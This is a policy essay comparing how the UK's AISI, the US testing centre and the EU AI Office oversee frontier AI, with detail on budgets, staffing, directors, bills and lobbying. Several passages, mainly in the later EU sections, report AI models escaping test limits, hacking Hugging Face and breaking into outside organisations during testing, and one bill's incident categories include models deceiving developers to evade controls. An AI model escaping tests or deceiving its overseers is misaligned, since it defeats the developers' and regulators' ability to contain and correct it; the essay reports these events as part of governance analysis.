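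Burnham's intervention had other causes besides the letter. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham thought AI had probably assisted it. He had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda. In a transcript published by the committee member Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), Burnham attributes his intervention to conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as to AISI.

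Even so, this looks like a policy window in Kingdon's sense. The attack had drawn attention to AI, and the coming G20 presidency gave Burnham a political reason to act. AISI had spent three years preparing for such a moment. It had its own data, and on the day of Burnham's speech it published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. A government that started hiring researchers after the attack could not have produced either in a week. Whether the window leads to more than a speech and a committee will depend on what the G20 and Parliament do next.

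### Goodwill or law

Critics of the British arrangement mostly admire the institute and want it to have more authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than its developer does. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's rules, including no legal right of access to models and no power to halt their use. Speakers at an event in Parliament in September had also asked for AISI to have a statutory basis (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

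In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair reminded Narayan that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. MPs have also had trouble getting information from AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, then offered a date during a recess.

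Ministers have usually replied that existing regulators should control most AI where people use it, with AISI providing evidence, as Narayan did in a written answer in April 2026. This is sensible for most products, because a medical regulator knows more about the dangers of a diagnostic tool than an AI institute does. It works badly for the danger in the November letter. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, the model has no customers, so regulators of hospitals or banks have no reason to examine it.

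The better argument for relying on goodwill is that it has worked. Through AISI, the UK sees models that almost no other government does, and companies may be more candid with a body that cannot fine them. Legal powers would also have limited reach. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British order to halt a release might only keep the model out of the UK, and a company that disliked the rules could launch elsewhere first. But voluntary access is least secure when a company has bad news to hide. The government could make access compulsory and leave enforcement to a separate regulator, which would preserve some of the candour.

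In his October speech Narayan compared the present to the industrial revolution. Laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the example to argue that laws are not enough without institutions that have the expertise to act. The example supports his critics at least as well, because the inspectors had laws to enforce.

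The government's position changed during 2026. In August Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing if it seemed useful, and by October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". Burnham's four guardrails included independent checks on developers, and he suggested the experts might work inside the companies. But on 30 November he was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, and the only bill in his announcement was about cyber security.

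## The US: a small testing centre and its losses

The American counterpart to AISI is a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

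The UK's AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no legal power over AI companies. The US government has such power, and used it in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's newest models, but it gives very little money to the centre whose job is to judge how dangerous such models are.

### From safety to super intelligence

At first the institute's testing depended entirely on companies' consent. Under President Biden, who had ordered its creation, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models and follow the administration's testing guidelines. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards that manufacturers have to meet, but the institute had no comparable authority over AI models.

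The Trump administration presented the removal of "safety" from the centre's name as a change of purpose. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Senators were rewriting the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws the same week, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, so the renaming fitted a wider effort to loosen the rules.

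Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation. The stated aims did change in this way, but Lutnick also promised that the centre would go on evaluating commercial AI systems and keep them secure by national security standards, which covers much of what a safety institute would do. Researchers at CAISI could still test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, but they may have found it harder to justify studying loss of control as a way to support innovation.

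As of 2026, the federal agency's name includes "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press. The name therefore doesn't show whether officials are preparing for systems more capable than people, or whether the government has moved away from the White House's 2016 conclusion that superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

The centre was easy to rename because Congress had never established it in law. An administration could change its name, aims and leaders without Congress's approval.

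### Ten million dollars

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British AISI's budget, even though the largest AI companies are American.

Its staff numbers are less certain. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" without giving a headcount. McAleese estimated that it had ten full-time equivalents in 2025, all non-technical. That would be odd for a body that tests models, so the figure is best treated as a rough guess.

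The budget offers a way to check it. If AISI has 100 technical experts and $80 million, it has about 1.25 experts for each million dollars. At the same ratio, the American centre could support

technical experts = 10 × 1.25 = 12.5

This is crude, because AISI also spends money on computing power and outside partners, and CAISI may be able to borrow people from the rest of NIST. Still, both methods suggest a team of around a dozen, perhaps a few dozen at most. A team that small can usefully test a few models, but it would struggle to follow every release from several companies while also writing standards.

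### How the centre lost people

The first large loss probably came in 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed many federal employees who were still on probation. Most such employees are in their first year or two in a post, and they have less protection against dismissal than established staff. The institute was about 15 months old when the dismissals began, so apart from people NIST already employed, almost everyone there was a recent hire. It is unclear how many of them left.

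Cuts of this kind do the most damage to new offices, whatever their subject. An office that had started hiring in 2016 would have been safer. A government that has just noticed a problem will have few long-serving experts on it, so dismissing the newest employees removes much of the expertise it has just acquired.

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. He started on a Monday and was gone by Thursday. The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall had experience managing government research but not building frontier AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he was resigning after three months. According to Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*,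 the department gave no reason.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director of the centre as well (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). He had already been overseeing the centre, and he still had the whole of NIST to run. By November the centre still had no permanent director.

Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, left at about the same time as Fall. He had been with the institute since 2024. Someone with his background is much harder to replace than an administrator, because few people have done that kind of research and most of them can earn far more elsewhere.

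### Why Burns lasted four days

Accounts of Burns's removal differ on who was responsible. A Commerce official told Mitchell that, while Burns was still completing the hiring process, the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post's anonymous sources blamed the White House. According to Slashdot's summary of the Post's report, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), White House officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason, though it may have relied on the Post.

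The Post's explanation is more informative than the department's and fits the government's dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain. The government was inconsistent, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time. But the administration was in a public fight with Anthropic, so it had an obvious political reason not to put a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's models.

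It is harder to say whether Burns's links to the AI safety community played any part, though some circumstantial evidence suggests they could have. Three days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It reported that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House, had used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest.

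Matheny had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and 80,000 Hours cites its early work on chip exports as a success. So the same career can look like good preparation to one observer and capture by a private interest to another. People who worry about AGI often agree about policy and have worked for the same few employers and funders, so their positions would overlap somewhat with Anthropic's even if nobody was acting on the company's behalf. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether the overlap comes from this shared background or from people acting for the company.

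By September the administration was openly attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics saw the attacks as an attempt to distract from growing public concern about AI. The attacks came five months after Burns left, so they are weak evidence about why he was removed.

Christiano's case is evidence against a general purge of people with ties to the safety community. His close association with it would have made him an obvious target, yet he stayed at the centre through the first year and a half of the Trump administration. A connection to Anthropic was probably enough to disqualify a director in April 2026, but it remains unproven whether ties to the safety community also played a part.

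The objection to Burns had some merit. A testing centre should judge a company's models impartially, and a director who has just left that company may still have friends there or own shares in it. Governments usually deal with this by making officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. That works less well here because there are so few leading AI companies that the director would have to stay out of much of the centre's work.

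But a government that rules out people from AI companies also rules out most of those who know how to test frontier models. AISI's best-known recruits came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a Washington newsletter, linked Burns's removal to the government's wider difficulty recruiting technical staff. The episode presumably made recruitment harder, since a researcher thinking of leaving a well-paid job for the centre now has to consider that the White House might reverse the appointment within a week.

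### Closer to the White House

White House officials were involved in running the centre well before the autumn. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it about six months earlier, around the time of the trouble over Burns. The report, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), also said that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men. In November two former government officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

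Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence and that the White House could change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts making such policy. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer written records. If an official softens a finding after a phone call from the White House, outsiders may have no way to find out.

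Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Britain's experience offers some support for this, since Hogarth's direct access to the prime minister helped him build AISI's predecessor quickly.

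AISI kept publishing, but in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. There could be a good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks may help attackers. But a centre could leave out the dangerous details, as AISI does, and still publish its conclusions. Without those conclusions, neither Congress nor a company's customers can check whether the centre found a problem or whether anyone acted on it.

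White House officials were already co-managing the centre when Congress noticed its lack of publications, which makes the worry about its independence more credible. This does not prove that the officials told the centre to stop publishing, because it had also just lost its director and at least one senior researcher, leaving fewer people to produce publications.

The promised benefits had not appeared by early November. The budget was still $10 million, though only a few weeks had passed since the reported plan and federal budgets rarely change that fast. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. In October, Trump had also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate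 federal work on AI. At least five senior people, all with other large jobs, have some part in directing the centre or the policy around it: Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton.

### Why it survived at all

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he could easily have also closed the centre, then a small institute with "safety" in its name. It probably stayed open mainly because of its role in national security. In 2025 Lutnick justified its work on grounds of national security and American competitiveness, which Republicans could support even if they disliked the previous administration's ideas about safety.

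This role became much more important in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the White House had spent the preceding months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. On 2 June Trump signed an order that invited developers to submit new models for voluntary review. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing", but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against a model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order and the export controls together amount to a licensing system. The administration needed somebody to assess these models, and the centre already existed.

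Mythos cannot explain why the centre survived 2025, but support from industry may have helped. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. A company that needs the government's approval, or may need it soon, benefits from competent and predictable testers. Five Democratic senators described the alternative that summer, complaining of "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and of opaque standards for judging their risks (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI's support also fits Pierson's argument that a policy gives some people a stake in keeping it. But that support should not reassure anyone who worries about the centre's independence, since a company may prefer a quick, friendly tester to a strict one.

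The centre and its basic function survived, but it lost many of its staff, so it is a weaker example of persistence than it first appears. The case for preferring lasting institutions to lasting rules depends on competent staff, and it fails if the institution loses them.

### Three bills and their missing staff

Congress came close to a proposal that would have addressed most of this. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. As Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, it would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, and Bullock thought this made the draft harmful overall even though it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed. It would also have established the centre in law and, according to Roll Call, authorised $100 million for each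 of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the present budget. At AISI's ratio it would support about 125 technical experts, a team slightly larger than the British one. (An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have had to provide the money.)

The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, now called the FRONTIER Act, dropped nearly all of that. An August post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill never mentioned the centre. The bill gave the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whose office was mentioned only in a line of the definitions. The earlier draft would have let the centre pay technical experts more than the standard federal scale allows. The July bill contained no such authority, no funding and very little power to charge fees.

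The under secretary would have had a great deal to do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets of rules due within 180 days:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that AI companies have to write
- how to license and oversee the independent organisations that would check those companies
- which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to count

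Writing federal rules requires consulting the public and answering its comments, so 180 days is tight even for an established office. The new office would have had to find a leader and staff first. It would also have had to license the checking organisations, receive incident reports and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders to suspend a model.

Some of these duties require specialists in AGI safety as well as good engineers. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the incidents that companies must report include losing control of a model and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. An official who receives such a report has to decide whether the model was deceptive or just wrong, and whether the company's fix is likely to work. The bill assumed that someone who could do this would be available within months.

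Trahan has since revised the bill, and by early December it had two serious competitors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much of the testing they assign to government staff.

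| Bill | Who would test models | Main demand on government staff |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Overseeing the testers, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Deciding whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing models, setting standards and enforcing limits |

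The SAFE AI Act would need by far the most people. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The outline they released on 19 November includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the later draft, government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. The centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

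A rough estimate shows the size of the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI companies at about five. If the government placed ten evaluators in each, it would need

resident evaluators = companies × evaluators per company = 5 × 10 = 50

Ten people per company is a guess. Five per company would make a total of 25, and twenty would make 100. Even 25 is twice the number of technical experts that the centre's budget would support at the British ratio, and it excludes everyone who would write the standards, read the incident reports or defend a decision in court. A total of 100 to 200 people seems more realistic. The US would then have to build an organisation at least as large as AISI while its government has been losing such people.

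If independent organisations did the testing, the government would need fewer testers of its own, but those organisations would still have to hire people to do the work. Audit firms may find this easier because they can pay more than a federal agency. However, they would be recruiting from the same small group of researchers as the regulator that has to check their work. They may already have started, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Some auditors might eventually move into government with the right experience, but for the next year or two the competition will probably make the regulator's job harder.

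The institute prefers to leave open who should do the assessments. It says that with so few companies to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. It adds that a requirement to pass an assessment before release is only as effective as the centre's capacity allows. The MONITOR Act illustrates the problem. If companies can't release a model without approval and the office has too few people, either releases wait or officials approve them without looking closely. Companies would press for the latter, and so might a White House worried about competition with China.

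Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. That is a long wait given how fast AI is advancing, though it is more reasonable for hiring, since the UK took 11 months to hire its first thirty or so researchers even with a prime minister removing obstacles. However, the commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders, including orders to halt a model, almost at once. For a year and a half, the secretary would have to rely on whatever evidence the existing centre could provide.

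More money and higher pay would solve part of the recruitment problem, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, may well be willing to vote for both. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective effort on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise. But a higher salary would not have kept Burns in his job. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have appointed the new under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. Requiring confirmation would make it much harder to quietly install a replacement the same week, though a president could still dismiss the under secretary.

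## The EU: rules for general-purpose models and the office that enforces them

The AI Act, a European Union law that came into force in 2024 and applies in stages, created legal powers that Britain's AISI lacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information about the most capable AI models, test them, fine their developers and take a model off the European market. The Commission's first draft of the law contained almost none of these powers because it hardly covered general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks.

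### The gap in the first draft

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to how it is used. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens for trustworthiness, and require checks before anyone sold AI for high-risk uses, such as education, employment or law enforcement. An estimated 10 to 15% of AI systems were high-risk, and most of the rest would face few rules or none.

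Rules that depend on how a system is used work for a program that screens job applications, but not for a large language model, which may screen applications for one customer and write poems for another. The company that adapts the model for hiring has to comply, while the model's developer may have no duties at all. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes from the Council, which represents national governments, showing that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the group's interpretations need some care. Much of the evidence about these negotiations comes from documents it obtained.

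Before the draft, Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor on the Commission's expert group, had proposed red lines for AGI and for AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), people did not take him seriously.

The Council first included general-purpose AI in a compromise draft of the Act in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 France, which was chairing the Council, proposed that developers assess these systems against a lighter version of the high-risk rules. The Commission now agreed that the Act should cover them. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted to leave general-purpose AI out. Critics of the original draft had warned about health, safety and fundamental rights, which are much broader concerns than AGI.

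Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems were "not themselves high-risk" and that some of the proposed rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft argued that the Act needed no section on general-purpose systems. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model for a risky purpose. They had a point, since a developer cannot foresee every use. But a small firm that adapts a model can't inspect how the developer trained it, and can do little about a dangerous ability it finds in the model.

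In late 2022 the Council agreed that some of the requirements for high-risk AI should also apply to general-purpose AI, and left the Commission to work out the details.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Members of the European Parliament had been discussing general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but they could no longer postpone the subject.

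Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led the Parliament's work on the Act. In March 2023 they proposed treating as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were "not risky at all". The Parliament's final position, in June, was more selective. It created a category of "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Their developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, however the models were eventually used. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, said the Parliament wanted to cover the whole chain from developer to user so that developers would catch problems early.

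This is close to Kingdon's account of a policy window. ChatGPT drew attention to a problem for which officials had already been drafting rules for a year. If the Council had not raised general-purpose AI in 2021, the Parliament might still have acted, but it would have had to start drafting from scratch mid-negotiation.

### Who had access, and who had influence

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten. Members of the Parliament were a little more balanced, but 185 of their 277 declared meetings were still with industry.

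So at most 12 of the 97 meetings were with civil society groups that work on AGI safety. The real number was probably much lower, because most civil society groups concerned with AI work on privacy, discrimination or consumer rights. Corporate Europe Observatory itself was suspicious of talk about existential risk, which it thought gave technology companies access to politicians and distracted from harm that AI was already causing.

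The count is good evidence of unequal access, but it covers meetings about AI in general and doesn't measure what anyone achieved in them.

The companies' papers reveal more about what they wanted. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred wording beside each official draft. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. In August 2023, the US government also suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

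Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and attributes the Parliament's retreat from its March proposal to lobbying. The timing fits, since members declared 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other. But Voss's objection was reasonable, and a special category for foundation models was a sensible answer to it. Lobbying may well have contributed without being the main cause.

The same caution applies to organisations on the other side. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended that the legal term "general-purpose AI" cover foundation models and systems that generate text or images. The final Act does use a single broad category, but Gstrein and colleagues suggest this was because legislators valued a flexible definition. The Future Society, another nonprofit, warned negotiators about companies that raced towards AGI while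 describing its dangers. By October 2023 the negotiators were considering outside audits for the most capable models, as safety advocates wanted, though nobody has shown that these groups persuaded them. The influence of Benifei and Tudorache is much easier to establish, because they had formal power over the Parliament's text.

### How the rules survived

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had itself proposed rules for such systems the year before. Since then it had gained an AI developer, Mistral AI, which was founded in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

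Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* disputed the governments' claim that no other product faces rules at this level. Shrishak (2023), in an opinion piece for Euronews, used the governments' own economic argument against them, predicting that an exemption would help American companies dominate. European firms would mostly build on other companies' models, so they stood to bear duties from which the developers were exempt.

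The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and only those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would have heavier ones. A code of practice would supply much of the detail. The split between light and heavy duties probably made the deal tolerable to France and Germany, because a small developer could expect to avoid the heavier ones, at least for a while. Everyone was also short of time, since a failure to agree before the European elections of 2024 could have sunk the whole Act, including the parts that governments liked. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

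Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the deal severely watered down most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI. That is fair compared with what the Parliament had asked for, but the 2021 draft had no such duties, and three of the EU's largest governments had just tried to remove them. A few legislators with a text ready, backed by a handful of outside groups, got binding rules through while industry was having seven times as many senior Commission meetings as civil society. ChatGPT gave them the opportunity, and they might well have failed a year earlier.

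### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model may pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies now have a legal duty to address loss of control, a subject that people had earlier dismissed in an expert group.

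The voluntary Code of Practice is meant to explain how to assess such a risk, which the Act does not do in detail. Developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have promised under the Code to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including Google.

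Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. They probably had more influence over what safety means in practice than most of the legislators who voted for the Act, though feedback workshops with more than 1,000 participants limited their discretion. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports complaints from campaign groups that the largest companies had privileged access to the process.

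### Too few people to enforce it

The Commission created the EU AI Office in January 2024 to supervise general-purpose models, among many other tasks. Its regulation and compliance unit and its AI safety unit do most of the enforcement. The safety unit examines how developers manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. McAleese's 2025 estimate of 50 safety staff was close, but he wrongly listed them all as non-technical.

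| | People |
|---|---|
| AI Office, autumn 2025 | Over 125 |
| AI Office, 2026 | Over 140 |
| Safety unit, 2026 | 36 to just over 40 |
| Safety and compliance units together, July 2026 | 71 |
| Further posts expected in those two units during 2027 | About 40 |
| Axel Voss's minimum for the two units | 200 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030 | 160 |

The figures for the two units and their new posts come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). If the Commission fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, a little over half of what Voss wanted. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion of 38 people as enforcement began. If these are the same posts, most of the new staff had not yet arrived when the Office's powers took effect.

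Pour Demain, a policy organisation, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Pour Demain and Voss were both arguing for a larger office, so their targets are more opinion than measurement. But a rough calculation also suggests that the office needs more staff. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that about ten developers would fall into the top tier then under discussion. If the number is similar today, the safety unit has about four people for each company, and they also have to write guidance and develop tests.

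The Office has struggled to hire for several reasons, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described in 2025:

- Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, but a leading company may pay a researcher over a million dollars.
- Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities across 27 countries.
- Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.
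- Many European specialists prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels.

Senior posts were especially slow to fill. Applications for the lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the end of July 2026. The safety unit still had no permanent head in autumn 2025, after the rules it was supposed to supervise had taken effect.

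AISI had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than the usual civil service rates. Its initial £100 million was more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The Office would struggle to change the citizenship rule and the pay scales by itself, but the Commission could presumably have hired a scientific adviser in less than 19 months.

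The Office has recruited some very capable people, including Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from AISI. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. In transfers like these, one government gains expertise that another loses, so counting each new arrival as a gain would exaggerate how fast public expertise is growing.

### Delays to the rest of the Act

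In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated concern was that technical standards and testing bodies would not be ready. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) allege that the wider package closely followed the positions of large technology companies.

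National governments were late too. Each was supposed to set up a contact point by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The amendments did not change the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The provisions that negotiators added last therefore took effect before the high-risk rules at the centre of the original draft. This is some evidence against the view that the earliest choices are the hardest to change, although the EU has postponed the high-risk rules rather than repealed them.

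### First uses of the new powers

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Office could only talk to developers about compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

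The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. The requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

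In July, before the Office could fine anyone, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI had also failed to send a report that the Act required about an earlier escape, in May.

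In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that leading developers had received requests about security and outside evaluation, but did not name the developers (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

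It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission holds that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Some lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research and largely follows product safety law, which applies when a company puts something on the market. A model that escapes from a test may never have reached the market. Microsoft had asked for an exemption for such models in 2023, though legislators working from product law might have written one without the request. The Commission's reading would give the EU legal authority over unreleased models, which the UK lacks. Otherwise, the Act does not cover the stage at which loss of control is most likely to appear first.

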